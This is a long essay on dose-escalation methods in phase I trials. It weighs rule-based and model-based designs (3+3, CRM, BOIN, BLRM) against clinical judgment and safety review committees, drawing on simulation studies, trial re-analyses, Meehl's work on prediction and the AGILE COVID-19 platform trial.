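Park and colleagues simulated 5,000 trials for each of nine sets of toxicity rates, with five doses and up to 30 patients. At a 30 percent target, the 3+3 picked the right dose 35 percent of the time on average. The CRM picked it 25 percentage points more often, and BOIN 26 points. Letting cohort sizes vary as they did in the real trials reduced the accuracy of both the CRM and BOIN by less than one point.

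However, more of the simulated patients received doses above the MTD. Their share was 15 percentage points higher under the CRM than under the 3+3, and 11 points higher under BOIN. Yuan and colleagues argue that some of this is unavoidable, since a team has to try doses on both sides of the MTD to locate it. They add that a wrong choice in phase I can expose many more people in phase II to a dose that is too toxic or too weak. This is a serious argument, but it means that the first patients take on more risk partly for the sake of later ones.

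These figures also depend on how the designs were compared. A 3+3 trial often stops early, so Park and colleagues gave the remaining patients the dose it had selected, to keep the trials the same size. When that dose was below the MTD, none of those patients counted as overdosed. *Embracing model-based designs for dose-finding trials* cites simulations with the opposite result, in which the 3+3 put more patients on doses that were too high.

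A broader comparison shows that the statistical designs differ a good deal from one another. *Statistical Review and Evaluation*, by FDA reviewers Gao, Fernandes and Klein, summarizes a study by Zhou, Yuan and Nie (2018) that used 1,000 randomly generated sets of true DLT rates and a 25 percent target. The CRM and BOIN chose the right dose about 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the 3+3. The BLRM was the safest design, but it chose the right dose 5 to 10 points less often than the 3+3. BOIN did no better than the 3+3 at avoiding doses with DLT rates of 33 percent or more. An investigator could therefore reasonably prefer the BLRM if the priority is protecting the trial's own patients, or the CRM or BOIN if it is finding the right dose.

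Gao and colleagues warn that such findings depend on the scenarios and settings the researchers choose. The researchers here also had an interest in the outcome. Liu and Yuan, who devised BOIN, co-wrote the Park paper, and Yuan also worked on the broader comparison. Still, Wheeler and colleagues cite several other studies in which the CRM was more accurate than the 3+3, so the direction of the result is well supported, although its size varies with the setup.

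All of these designs assume that the DLT count is correct, even if it includes events wrongly blamed on the drug. Gao and colleagues add that BOIN may estimate toxicity poorly if side effects appear late or if toxicity does not rise steadily with dose, as can happen with drug combinations.

### Results from real trials

Silva, Yap and colleagues (2021), in *Would the Recommended Dose Have Been Different Using Novel Dose-Finding Designs*, applied the CRM and BOIN to the published results of 22 trials that had used the 3+3. With a 25 percent target, the CRM chose the same MTD as the original team in 12 trials, a dose one level higher in nine and a lower dose in the remaining trial. BOIN chose the same MTD in 14 trials and a dose one level higher in eight.

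Both designs chose a higher dose than the original teams in the same eight trials. In five of these, the disputed dose had caused two DLTs in six patients, a result for which the 3+3 and BOIN give different decisions in the table above. The original teams' chosen doses in the eight trials had low observed DLT rates, with a median of zero, so some of these teams may well have stopped too low. The re-analysis cannot prove this, because two DLTs in six patients is compatible with a true rate well above 50 percent, and no one treated more patients at the disputed doses.

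Silva and colleagues also re-ran each trial from the start, letting the new designs assign the doses. The conclusion was similar, with a higher dose in about a third of the trials. This second test is partly a simulation, because a CRM trial that starts at a middle dose soon needs outcomes from more patients at that dose than the original trial treated. The researchers generated about half of the CRM outcomes and a quarter of the BOIN outcomes by computer.

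Trials that used a model offer more direct evidence on safety. *Adaptive dose-finding studies* (Iasonos and O'Quigley, 2014) reviewed 53 cancer trials published from 2003 to 2013 that used the CRM or a close relative, including versions with overdose control. A typical trial tested five doses in 25 to 35 patients over two years. On average, 18 percent of patients had a DLT, and the DLT rate at doses above the MTD was 36 percent. About 39 percent of patients received the MTD, and 74 percent received the MTD or a dose next to it.

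These numbers are evidence against the fear that a model will quickly escalate patients to dangerous doses. An 18 percent DLT rate is below the target that most such trials set, and Iasonos and O'Quigley note that it is lower than in previous reports. But the review has no matched group of 3+3 trials, and the patients and drugs may have differed from those in the earlier reports. Trials that went badly may not have been published. O'Quigley is also one of the CRM's inventors. Because the trial teams could reject the model's dose recommendations, the results reflect the use of models under medical supervision.

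Claims that models reduce the number of patients needed call for similar care. Wheeler and colleagues describe a trial of rViscumin, a plant-derived protein, that found an MTD of 5,600 nanograms per kilogram after treating 37 people. A 3+3 trial would have treated at least 36 people below that dose. Much of the reduction came from the first stage, in which ten patients each received a higher dose than the one before, and the team had not yet fitted any model. Accelerated titration has the same advantage and needs no statistics during the trial.

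### Judgments made before the first patient

Critics of models can accept all the accuracy figures and still object that judgment has moved into the design stage, where a few people choose the target, the prior and the dose levels months before the first patient arrives. These choices affect every later decision, and most outsiders cannot easily check them.

Changing the target DLT rate alone can change the recommended dose. When Silva and colleagues raised the target from 25 to 30 percent and fitted the CRM to the same published data, the recommended dose rose by one level in nine of the 22 trials. In one of those trials, both patients treated at the newly recommended dose had had DLTs. An overdose limit would probably have ruled out that dose, but someone has to choose that limit too. With BOIN, the same change in target altered the recommendation in only one trial.

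The skeleton and the spacing of the doses matter too. Wheeler and colleagues warn that a skeleton with guesses too close together slows escalation, while one with guesses too far apart makes it harder for the trial to settle on the MTD. If the target rate lies between two available doses, the trial may alternate between a dose that is too high and one that is too low. In the BLRM, the prior depends on the reference dose, which is a guess at the MTD that the trial is meant to find.

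The leukemia trial described earlier shows how hard it can be to separate the guesses from the data. Its investigators started with a skeleton of 5, 10, 15, 33 and 50 percent, based on Chinese experience with a related drug. After 18 patients, the estimates were 6, 12, 17, 36 and 53 percent. The guess for the chosen dose was apparently good, since four of the 12 patients who took it had DLTs. But nobody took the second or fifth dose, so those estimates came entirely from the curve and from results at other doses.

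Even specialists can miss a mathematical error. When Gao and colleagues reviewed BOIN in 2020, they found that part of the derivation in Liu and Yuan's 2015 article did not hold in general. The designers had to revise the proof and slightly change the rule for lowering the dose. The change did not affect the simulated trials, and the standard boundaries stayed the same. But the FDA's endorsement covers only the revised version in which all three starting probabilities are equal, and the reviewers recommended publishing a correction.

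Yuan and colleagues point to a worse fault in a competing design, the modified toxicity probability interval design, which scores each range of toxicity rates by dividing its probability by its width. In their example, the target rate is 20 percent and there is a 90 percent chance that the current dose is too toxic. The next patient still gets that dose, because the acceptable range is so narrow that dividing by its width inflates its score. A physician who saw only the recommendation could not detect this problem.

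Many people who might want to check a model also lack the training or software to do so. *Embracing model-based designs for dose-finding trials* reports a survey of 79 clinicians, statisticians and others involved in or interested in such trials. Of the barriers to using models, lack of training was the most common, and 57 percent named it. Only 53 percent of the statisticians who answered had access to specialized software. An ethics committee is likely to have less training and less access to software than this group.

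Defenders of models reply that teams at least write down and test these judgments before any patient is at risk. Wheeler and colleagues advise teams to simulate the design under a wide range of conditions, including when every dose is too toxic and when every dose is too weak. They also recommend recording the random seed, so that others can repeat the simulation exactly, and putting the results in a report for the ethics committee. *Practical recommendations for implementing a Bayesian adaptive phase I design* (Ewings, Saunders and colleagues, 2022) sets out who should supply each setting and when, using a COVID-19 treatment trial as its example.

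Teams can also tune a model until its behavior matches what physicians would accept. In Viola, a trial in patients whose leukemia had returned after a transplant, the clinicians wanted to stop if they saw an unexpected number of DLTs at the lowest dose. The statisticians turned this into a rule that the trial would stop if there was more than a 72 percent chance that the DLT risk at that dose was at least 10 percentage points above the target. The 72 percent threshold is not intuitive, but because it was fixed, the team could not quietly loosen it after bad results.

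This reply is strong against the worry that a team will adjust the model once results come in, but weaker against the worry that it will choose permissive settings from the start, since the same team also picks the scenarios for its simulations. A high target toxicity rate is at least visible in the protocol, and an ethics committee can ask for a lower one. For example, after one DLT in six patients, a BOIN team would stay at the same dose with a 20 percent target but could escalate with a 30 percent target.

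A prior is harder for a committee to judge, but its members can see its effects without understanding it. The Viola team drew up dose transition pathways, which list the dose that would follow every possible result in the next few cohorts. A physician who knows no statistics can look up what happens after two DLTs in three patients and object before the trial begins if the dose would stay the same.

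## The case for clinical judgment

A rule or a model gives the same next dose for two trials with the same DLT counts, but a physician can see important differences between them. Suppose that in each of two trials, six patients receive the third dose level and one has a DLT. In the first trial, the DLT is a drop in platelets that clears up within two weeks, and the other five patients feel well. In the second, it is liver failure that requires intensive care, and the other five patients are nauseated and exhausted for a month. Under the 3+3 design, both teams would escalate, but a physician would have good reason to escalate only in the first trial.

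### What a yes-or-no count leaves out

Frankel, Garrett-Mayer and Krailo (2022), in *Explicit underdose control based on toxicity*, point out that the main result from each patient is whether they had a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), usually in the first cycle. This result doesn't show whether a patient came close to a DLT, whether a DLT was unusually devastating, or what happened in later cycles. It also omits biological measurements such as blood levels of the drug, which can give an early warning. If doubling the dose makes the blood level five times as high, the next doubling could be far more dangerous than clinicians would expect after treating three patients without incident. Frankel and colleagues add that if nobody has a DLT but every patient has moderate toxicity, the dose may still be too high in some settings.

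A DLT count can miss severe harm if the team expected it. Many lung-cancer patients who have chemotherapy and radiotherapy together develop grade 3 dysphagia, which is severe difficulty swallowing. Because it is so common, teams usually don't define it as a DLT. But van Werkhoven, Hinsley and colleagues point out in *Practicalities in running early-phase trials* (2020) that if every patient at one dose developed it, that dose might be above the MTD. If a third of such patients would have the problem anyway, all six at a dose would have it by chance only about once in 700 times, but the DLT count would still be zero.

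Van Werkhoven and colleagues would prefer teams to set a maximum acceptable rate for such side effects in advance. But they doubt anyone can foresee every case, and give new evidence from outside the trial as another example. A team might learn halfway through that a similar drug has damaged patients' hearts elsewhere, and the DLTs in its own trial would not reflect that. They conclude that a team should never follow a model's recommendation blindly.

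Pooled trial records suggest that a first-cycle DLT count misses much of a drug's toxicity. *Towards new methods for the determination of dose limiting toxicities* (Postel-Vinay, Collette and colleagues, 2014) combined data on 2,084 patients from 54 trials of targeted cancer drugs, which act on particular molecules in the tumor and are often taken for months. Patients had 936 toxicities of grade 3 or above in the first cycle and 1,087 in the next five. In 18.6 percent of patients, the first grade 3 toxicity came after the first cycle, when most trials no longer counted toxicities as DLTs. About 15 percent of patients received less than three-quarters of the intended dose in the first cycle, but only 9.1 percent of those patients had a DLT as their protocol defined it.

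*Delayed adverse events in phase I trials* (Welsh, Spicer and Sarker, 2018) reviewed the records of 127 patients in 15 trials at a London hospital. Toxicity led doctors to interrupt treatment, reduce the dose or take a patient off the trial 37 times. Grade 2 events contributed to these changes more often than grade 3 events (26 against 20). Only 10 of the 37 changes involved a DLT inside the observation window, so a dose rule based on DLT counts would have excluded the other 27. The sample is small, since the 37 changes involved only 28 patients, and the study was retrospective. But both studies suggest that dose rules leave out much of the toxicity that makes a dose hard to tolerate.

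### Putting more into the formula

A statistician could accept all of this and reply that the fault lies with the DLT count, and that a better formula would use more data. The TiTE-CRM, a version of the CRM for side effects that appear late, is a good example. It gives each patient without a DLT a weight equal to the share of the observation window that the patient has completed:

w = t / T

Here t is the patient's follow-up so far and T is the length of the window. A patient who has a DLT gets a weight of 1 immediately. If the estimated DLT risk at a dose is 30 percent, a patient who has finished the window without a DLT contributes 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 to the calculation described earlier for the CRM. A patient who is halfway through without a DLT contributes 1 − (0.5 × 0.30) = 0.85. This is weaker evidence of safety because it is closer to 1, the contribution of a patient with no follow-up.

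Teams can also use clinical knowledge to set the weights given to follow-up time. Van Werkhoven and colleagues describe a trial of olaparib with radiotherapy for lung cancer that had a one-year window for observing toxicity. The doctors expected about as many early toxicities as late ones, so the first three months carried as much weight as the remaining nine. If a patient had taken less than 80 percent of the planned olaparib and had no DLT, follow-up counted only up to the last day of full treatment. CHARIOT, a similar trial in esophageal cancer, had no such rule for incomplete treatment. Instead, the group running the trial considers how much treatment each patient received when it decides on doses, and can ask an independent committee for advice.

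Most statistical designs still use little of this information. Riviere and colleagues found 491 papers that proposed new designs for early cancer trials. Of these, 132 could handle late toxicity, and 89 used more detail than a yes-or-no DLT, such as a weighted score of toxicity grades. Only 23 used drug levels in the body, and four used patients' own reports. Fewer than 3 percent of all 722 papers in the review explicitly used data from outside the trial. So for now, much of what a DLT count leaves out can affect the dose only if someone at the meeting brings it up.

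Physicians also miss symptoms, and they can't take into account those they never hear about. According to *Statistical methods and data visualisation of patient-reported outcomes*, a review of dose-finding trials in cancer, clinicians may grade fatigue and nausea inconsistently and underreport them. Postel-Vinay (2015), in *Redefining Dose-Limiting Toxicity*, observed that phase I teams are inconsistent about counting prolonged moderate toxicities as dose-limiting and almost never report them.

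### Better doses from less repeatable decisions

Frankel and colleagues respond to a proposal for "underdose control," an addition to the BLRM that would steer a team away from doses with too little toxicity. They ask what such a rule adds if the principal investigator has seen the patients and prefers not to escalate. The model's starting assumptions came partly from that investigator's answers to abstract questions before the trial. The investigator still has the knowledge behind those answers and now also has the patients' results.

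Frankel and colleagues also question how statisticians compare designs in simulations, which is by how often each one finds the dose with the target DLT rate. They argue that no clinical data support any particular target, and that the MTD is not necessarily the dose patients should take in phase II. If so, the CRM's and BOIN's advantage over the 3+3 in simulations matters less than it seems, because finding the dose with a 25 percent DLT rate more often helps only if 25 percent is the right target. They report that the original BLRM paper's first author now prefers an acceptable range, for example 0 to 15 percent, depending on the clinical setting.

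The boldest claim for clinical judgment is that it can improve the choice of dose and make phase I results more reproducible, even if it makes the procedure less mathematically repeatable. A procedure is mathematically repeatable if the same data always lead to the same decision. But no second trial will enroll the same patients in the same order, so the practical test is whether it would arrive at a similar dose. Suppose two of six patients have DLTs, and both had livers weakened by earlier treatment. The team would abandon the dose under the 3+3. A physician might discount those two results and end up nearer the dose that a trial with more typical patients would have chosen.

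This could well happen, but judgment can also add variation. Another physician might see the same two patients as a warning about everyone with a weak liver, and stop. Frankel and colleagues offer no data on whether judgment removes more chance variation than it adds, and they call their view "just an opinion." They also don't ask for unlimited discretion. They note that ethics boards require statistical rules so that no investigator can expose patients to unbounded risk.

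Supporters of judgment can also appeal to the principle that medical decisions belong to a physician. An investigator who thinks a dose is unsafe remains legally responsible for the participants' care, even if a formula allows the dose. The principle clearly supports a doctor who withholds a dose or withdraws a patient. It gives much weaker support to a doctor who wants to go beyond the protocol, because the ethics committee approved the trial on the understanding that the team would follow the protocol.

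Some protocols with fixed DLT counts also let clinicians veto escalation. *Tolerogenic dendritic cell-based treatment for multiple sclerosis (MS)* describes two cell-therapy trials in which the team may escalate after DLTs in none of three patients, one of four or two of five, but only if the investigators and an independent safety board find the results satisfactory after at least three months of follow-up. Two DLTs in five patients is a rate of 40 percent, so this review is an important safeguard.

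### Meehl and the broken leg

The best-known evidence against expert judgment comes from psychology. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether experts or formulas make better predictions about people when both have the same information. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, define the clinical method as human judgment based on informal thought and sometimes on discussion with others, such as a case conference. A safety review committee that chooses a dose through discussion is therefore using the clinical method, just as a doctor relying on their own judgment would be.

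The earliest study Meehl found was about parole. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, recounts how the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave prisoners in Illinois one point for each of 21 favorable factors, such as having held a job, and compared a cutoff of ten points with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists. Among the men each method marked as likely to succeed on parole, the cutoff was right 86 percent of the time and the psychiatrists 85 and 80 percent. Among those marked as likely to fail, the cutoff was right 51 percent of the time and the psychiatrists 30 and 51 percent. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain," while the cutoff gave a prediction for every man.

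Later studies mostly agreed. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, combined studies that compared the two methods on questions of human health and behavior. Mechanical prediction was about 10 percent more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. Recht counts 136 comparisons and reports that clinicians were substantially better in fewer than 6 percent. The two methods did about equally well in most of the rest. A second meta-analysis, by Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), covered 48 predictions. The formula was more accurate in 52 percent of them and the clinicians in 10 percent.

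Recht argues that this result follows almost automatically from the way researchers keep score. Suppose that 100 past patients had the same recorded data and 30 of them had a DLT. A forecaster gives each similar new patient a probability p of a DLT, and the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 for a DLT, 0 for none). If the new patients resemble the old ones, the average penalty is

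0.3 × (1 − p)² + 0.7 × p²

The penalty reaches its minimum of 0.21 when p is 0.3, the rate among past patients. A physician who forecast 10 percent for everyone would average 0.25, as would one who switched between 10 and 50 percent for reasons unrelated to the outcome. A physician needs information that is not in the recorded data to beat the formula.

Meehl accepted that a person can improve on a statistical prediction by knowing a rare, decisive fact that it leaves out. In his famous example, a table based on past behavior gives a 90 percent chance that a professor will go to the movies on Friday. The professor has just broken a leg, which the table doesn't account for, so anyone who knows about the injury will put the chance near zero.

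But Meehl did not think such cases entitled experts to make exceptions whenever they felt sure. When an expert often says "this one is different," we can check how many of those predictions come true. If the expert has a worse record than the table even in those cases, Meehl wrote, "we would be well advised to ignore him."

### Six patients and a new drug

These studies apply only in part to dose escalation. In Meehl's comparison, the clinician and the formula use the same data. In a dose-escalation trial, the physician usually knows far more than the DLT count, so facts that justify overriding the formula, which Meehl called "broken legs", are probably more common than in a parole office with 21 recorded factors. But Meehl also distinguished the kind of data from the method of combining them, which weakens the case for physicians' judgment. If a DLT count omits blood levels, that is a reason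 to use them, but it doesn't show that a committee would weigh them better in discussion than a statistician could in a formula.

The formulas also differ in the data behind them. Burgess had records of how earlier parolees had behaved, and Recht stresses that statistical prediction works only if the future resembles the past. Nobody has such records for a drug new to humans. The 3+3's thresholds do not come from past patients' outcomes, and the CRM's skeleton is often an expert's guess. A finding that well-fitted formulas beat experts is therefore weak evidence that a formula built on six patients and a guess would beat them too.

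Dose-escalation decisions are also harder to score than parole decisions. A parole board eventually learns whether a prisoner reoffended, but a trial team never learns the true rate of dose-limiting toxicity at a dose. Even if it did, telling a physician who is right 60 percent of the time from a rule that is right 50 percent of the time would take nearly 400 decisions by each, at the usual statistical standards, and a dose-escalation trial may involve about ten. The lack of feedback also makes it hard for physicians to learn from experience. One who stops at the third dose never finds out how patients would have done on the fourth, and phase II results may arrive years later.

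Grove's meta-analysis is therefore weak evidence that the 3+3 or the CRM picks better doses than an experienced physician, but stronger evidence against trusting a physician's confidence alone. The case for judgment is strongest when the physician can name a fact that the formula leaves out, such as swallowing trouble in every patient or a death in another trial. A physician who has only the same DLT count as everyone else, but feels that the risk is lower than the model's estimate, is in a position where formulas have usually done better.

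### Data, experience and a record of reasons

Physicians need current and accurate data to judge a dose, and they need more of it than a model does. Van Werkhoven and colleagues report that sites sometimes enter data after long delays. The Netherlands Cancer Institute works around these delays with a small database that holds only what the model needs to calculate the next dose. A physician looking for a reason to override the model also needs data on lower-grade toxicities, later treatment cycles, drug levels in the blood and patients' own reports. Someone also has to check the entries against the hospital records. Some institutions do this before each dose decision and others only afterward, and the version of the international guideline on good clinical practice that van Werkhoven and colleagues consulted made no recommendation on the timing.

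Physicians need experience with the disease and the type of drug to know what is normal. Six patients with severe swallowing trouble will alarm only a physician who knows how many usually have it. Investigators in multi-center trials often rely on the sponsor for this experience, which is a problem when the sponsor wants to continue. Recht adds that heavy use of mechanical rules can erode expertise, as practitioners get used to deferring to them.

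Finally, the team should write down its reasons. Van Werkhoven and colleagues advise the statistician to archive the data, computer code and results behind every dose calculation so that regulators can inspect them. A judgment needs a similar record, made at the meeting before anyone knows how the next patients will do. It should state what the rule or model recommended, what the team chose instead, which fact led it to do so and what it expects to see in the next cohort. An inspector could then tell whether the team acted on a specific fact that the rule didn't account for or on a hunch. A unit that ran many trials could also review these records and count how often its exceptions were right, which is the test Meehl wanted experts to face.

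## The case for combining them: rules set the upper limit, a committee decides within it

A written record of reasons lets an inspector judge an exception after the next patients have taken the drug. A protocol can also limit in advance how much harm a bad exception could do. Under caution-only discretion, the rule or model sets the highest dose the next cohort may receive, and the people running the trial may choose that dose, a lower one or none.

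### Discretion in one direction

Suppose three patients take a new dose, and within two weeks all three have twice their usual blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear. A doubling is grade 2 on the standard scale, and the protocol counts only kidney events of grade 3 or above as DLTs, so none of the three patients has had a DLT. The 3+3 and BOIN would both allow escalation, and a CRM's estimate of DLT risk would fall.

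The investigator declines to escalate. If one in ten comparable patients would have such a rise anyway, the probability of all three having it by chance is 1 in 1,000, so the drug is probably straining their kidneys. The investigator can treat three more patients at the same dose with extra kidney tests, or go down a dose level. The rule allows either choice because it sets only a maximum dose.

Suppose two of three patients have DLTs, and the investigator feels sure that the next three would do better. If investigators may use their discretion only to be more cautious, this investigator cannot raise the dose. However, the limit depends on the number of DLTs recorded, so a team could still get around it by reclassifying one of the events.

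The main argument for letting a committee choose a lower dose than the rules allow, but not a higher one, is that wrongly raising a dose can do more harm than wrongly holding it. A team that holds the dose by mistake can raise it after the next cohort, but a team that raises it by mistake may kill someone. The arrangement also takes account of Meehl's warning about confident experts, since physicians can act on facts that the formula omits, but their misplaced confidence can't push the next cohort's dose above the limit.

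Some protocols let investigators choose a dose below the limit set by the rules. In *Phase I study of pemetrexed with sorafenib in advanced solid tumors*, the dose recommended for phase II could not exceed the MTD, but the investigators could set it lower based on the pattern of side effects and dose changes. A breast-cancer trial, *Dalpiciclib plus chidamide in HR + /HER2−advanced breast cancer*, shows why a team might choose a lower dose. One of four patients (25 percent) at the highest dose combination had a DLT, just under the trial's 26 percent boundary for escalation, but all four had to interrupt treatment within two cycles because of side effects. The trial ended with 12 patients treated at the combination one step lower and four at the highest.

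### A set of permitted doses

A model can give a committee several permitted doses to choose from. *Practical implementation of the partial ordering continual reassessment method* (Mozgunov, Jaki and colleagues, 2022) describes a Merck KGaA trial of niraparib, an approved cancer drug, with an experimental drug, M1774. Two doses of niraparib, five of M1774 and two schedules made 20 possible regimens. The committee may escalate to a regimen only if the model estimates less than a 25 percent chance that its DLT rate exceeds 35 percent. Among other limits, the team can raise only one element of the regimen at a time.

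The first three patients receive 200 milligrams of niraparib and 90 milligrams of M1774 daily. If none has a DLT, the committee may raise M1774 to 130 milligrams daily, or to 180 on a schedule with breaks, but not to 180 daily. If one does, the committee can no longer choose the starting regimen. If all three do, it can no longer choose any regimen with 200 milligrams of niraparib.

Mozgunov and colleagues simulated two kinds of committee across 20 sets of true DLT rates. One always took the model's top-ranked regimen, while the other picked at random from the permitted set, with better odds for higher-ranked ones. Picking at random lowered the share of trials that ended with an overly toxic regimen from 21 to 18 percent. The share that ended within the target range stayed at 68 percent, and the share that found the single best regimen fell from 39 to 36 percent. Some freedom below the limit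 therefore reduced accuracy only slightly. But a real committee that always chose the lowest permitted regimen would behave quite differently from one that picked at random.

### Every next step on paper

A committee can use its discretion better if it has dose transition pathways, which show in advance what dose the model would recommend after each possible sequence of results. A cohort of three has four possible results, from no DLTs to three, so three cohorts can produce 4³ = 64 sequences and ten cohorts more than a million. Yap, Billingham and colleagues (2017), in *Dose Transition Pathways*, therefore recommend printing a table of pathways for the first few cohorts and updating it as the trial proceeds.

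Their example is Viola, the leukemia trial whose stopping threshold the statisticians had tuned to the clinicians' wishes. All patients received azacitidine, and the team varied the dose of a second drug, lenalidomide, starting at 5 milligrams. Because some sequences end early, the table has 52 rows. Five of them show how it works:

| First cohort | Second cohort | Third cohort | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
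| 5 mg: 0/3 DLTs | 10 mg: 0/3 | 15 mg: 0/3 | 25 mg |
| 5 mg: 0/3 | 10 mg: 1/3 | 10 mg: 1/3 | 5 mg |
| 5 mg: 1/3 | 2.5 mg: 0/3 | 5 mg: 0/3 | 10 mg |
| 5 mg: 0/3 | 10 mg: 3/3 | Azacitidine alone: 2/3 | Azacitidine alone |
| 5 mg: 2/3 | Azacitidine alone: 2/3 | None | Stop |

In the third row, the model is more cautious than the 3+3 because it lowers the dose after a single DLT among the first three patients. In the fourth row, the model recommends treating more people at the lowest level even though five of nine patients have had DLTs, two of them at that level. It does so partly because three patients did well on 5 milligrams. A physician who thinks this is too lenient can plan in advance to stop if that sequence occurs.

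The table can also save waiting time. If one patient in the first cohort and the first two patients in the second have DLTs, the next dose is azacitidine alone whatever happens to the sixth patient, so the team can recruit for it immediately. The R package dtpcrm produces such tables, so teams no longer have to write their own code for them.

Yap and colleagues suggest that pathways may also reduce the need for a safety committee to meet after every cohort. Skipping those meetings would undo much of the benefit of combining a model with judgment. The pathways contain only DLT counts, so a committee that skipped a meeting because the table listed escalation would not learn, for example, that three patients had rising creatinine.

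### How a dose meeting runs

Kosov, Kloss and Bradley (2026), in *Beyond the IDMC*, describe good practice for safety review committees from the viewpoint of PSI, the contract research organization where all three work. The committee normally meets after the last patient's observation window ends, typically 21 to 28 days after dosing. Staff check and summarize the data, and the committee ideally meets by teleconference within 72 hours of receiving them. A DLT before then may prompt an earlier meeting.

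The sponsor sends a drug safety specialist and its medical monitor, the physician who follows safety across all the sites. The CRO's medical monitor may join them. In a trial with fewer than ten sites, every site that has enrolled a participant sends an investigator. In larger trials, a few investigators chosen in advance attend, so that the committee can still meet quickly. Kosov and colleagues would add one or two outsiders, partly because the regular members may never have seen a rare side effect. A statistician can advise but should not help decide.

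Members review each patient separately. They see a written account along with adverse events, laboratory results, vital signs, ECGs and drug levels, preferably plotted over time. This format matters when the committee may only be more cautious than the rules, because a DLT total does not show a doubling of creatinine that is obvious on a patient's chart. The data are often less complete and less thoroughly checked than they will be at the end of the trial. The committee's decision usually takes effect at once, and someone records the discussion, the decision and the supporting data during the meeting.

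A charter written before the trial sets out the committee's membership, the events that trigger a meeting, the data package and how the committee documents its decisions. Kosov and colleagues do not propose a voting rule, but the choice of rule can matter as much as the membership. For example, if five members judge independently and each has a 10 percent chance of objecting to a safe dose, a rule that lets any member veto escalation blocks it 41 percent of the time, while a majority vote blocks it less than 1 percent of the time. If the dose is dangerous and each member has a 60 percent chance of noticing, the veto rule blocks escalation 99 percent of the time and the majority vote 68 percent.

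Real committee members influence one another, so the true differences are probably smaller. Giving each investigator a veto still suits a trial where an overdose could kill, while a majority vote is better when delay is the greater danger. Under either arrangement, a committee with caution-only discretion cannot vote to raise the dose above the limit.

### AGILE

AGILE is a British platform trial in which researchers test a series of COVID-19 treatments under one master protocol. Ewings and colleagues describe how its committee handled molnupiravir, an antiviral pill. COVID-19 can itself cause severe symptoms, so the team gave the drug to four people in each cohort of six and usual care to the other two. They then estimated how much the drug added to the DLT risk. The clinicians aimed for an added risk of 20 percentage points. A dose counted as safe only if the probability that it added 30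 points or more was below 25 percent. The team could skip a dose level but could not more than double the dose.

The committee met after the last person in each cohort completed seven days of follow-up. Its report gave the estimated DLT risk at every dose with its uncertainty, the probability of unacceptable toxicity and the model's recommended dose. A statistician outside the unit running the trial checked the analysis by repeating it from the raw counts. Statisticians explained the model at the first meeting and gave short reminders at later ones.

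One participant took only two of ten planned doses, for reasons other than a DLT. This person still counted under the protocol, but recording "no DLT" could make the drug look safer than it was. The statisticians ran the model three times: once with the participant recorded as having no DLT, once with a DLT, and once with the participant excluded. The results hardly differed, so the committee did not have to settle how to classify the participant before choosing a dose. Any team with a disputed case could run the same check with little effort.

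No one in the trial had a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT), and the dose rose from 300 to 600 and then 800 milligrams twice a day. The committee then had to decide whether to treat six more people at 800 or end the phase. During the meeting, the statisticians entered every possible result for those six people into the model. Only the most extreme one, with DLTs in all four people on the drug and in neither control, would have lowered the recommended dose. The committee closed the phase and recommended 800 milligrams.

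*Optimal dose and safety of molnupiravir in patients with early SARS-CoV-2* reports an estimated 0.9 percent probability that this dose raised the DLT risk by 30 percentage points or more. Only four people had taken it. If the true DLT rate had been 40 percent, 30 points above the 10 percent the team had assumed for controls, there would still have been about a 13 percent chance that none of the four had a DLT. The much lower 0.9 percent estimate also depends on the results at lower doses and on the model's assumptions. Likewise, the result of the what-if exercise partly reflected how safe the dose looked and partly how little six more people could have changed the model's recommendation.

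AGILE's committee could choose whatever dose it thought most appropriate, so the trial did not strictly use caution-only discretion. Ewings and colleagues report that the clinicians came to trust the model as it matched their intuitions. But no DLTs occurred, so the clinicians had little reason to disagree with the model. The trial is therefore better evidence about how to inform a committee than about what happens when a committee wants a higher dose than the model recommends.

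*Optimal Dose and Safety of Intravenous Favipiravir in Hospitalized Patients With COVID‐19* describes a later AGILE trial that planned four doses from 600 to 2,400 milligrams twice daily and kept a 300-milligram dose in reserve. A lower reserve dose gives a cautious committee an alternative to stopping if the starting dose looks too high.

### Why the sponsor has a seat

Large late-stage trials often use an independent data monitoring committee, also known as a data and safety monitoring board. Kosov and colleagues compare it with the safety review committee:

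| | Safety review committee | Independent data monitoring committee |
|---|---|---|
| Usual stage | Phase I and early phase II | Late phase II and phase III |
| Members | Investigators and sponsor staff, sometimes with one or two outsiders | Outside experts only |
| Data | Detailed records of each patient | Mainly summary tables |
| Meetings | After each cohort | Often every three to six months |
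| Outcome | A decision that takes effect at once | A recommendation to the sponsor |

Early trials usually have a committee of investigators and sponsor staff because they need quick decisions about a few participants. An independent board that met twice a year would leave cohorts waiting for months. The investigators have also examined the participants, and the sponsor knows the drug's chemistry and animal results better than any outsider.

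These are good reasons to include investigators and the sponsor in the discussions, but weaker reasons to let them decide alone. Kosov and colleagues acknowledge that investigators' involvement raises concerns about bias. They also note that dose-escalation and expansion trials supported US approval for 46 uses of 36 targeted cancer drugs between 2012 and 2023. A sponsor's whole product may therefore depend on a trial that its own staff help to oversee.

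An independent board can work at the pace of an early trial. In *Intrathecal nivolumab in metastatic solid tumors with leptomeningeal disease*, a 3+3 trial of an immune drug delivered into the fluid around the brain and spinal cord, such a board reviewed the data after every cohort and approved each dose increase. When none of three patients had a DLT at the highest dose, 50 milligrams, the board asked for three more, and none of them had one either. If the true DLT rate had been 30 percent, the chance of seeing no DLTs would have been about 34 percent with three patients and 12 percent with six, so the extra patients gave stronger evidence that the true rate was lower.

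### What regulators ask for

Regulators define the independent committee more clearly than the sponsor's own safety review committee. In draft guidance from February 2024, quoted by Kosov and colleagues, the FDA describes a group that the sponsor establishes but that should be independent of both the sponsor and the conduct of the trial. This group recommends whether to continue, modify or stop the trial. Kosov and colleagues found no widely accepted definition of a safety review committee, so they proposed one. The current international guideline on good clinical practice, ICH E6(R3), adopted in January 2025, lets the sponsor decide whether to set up an independent committee.

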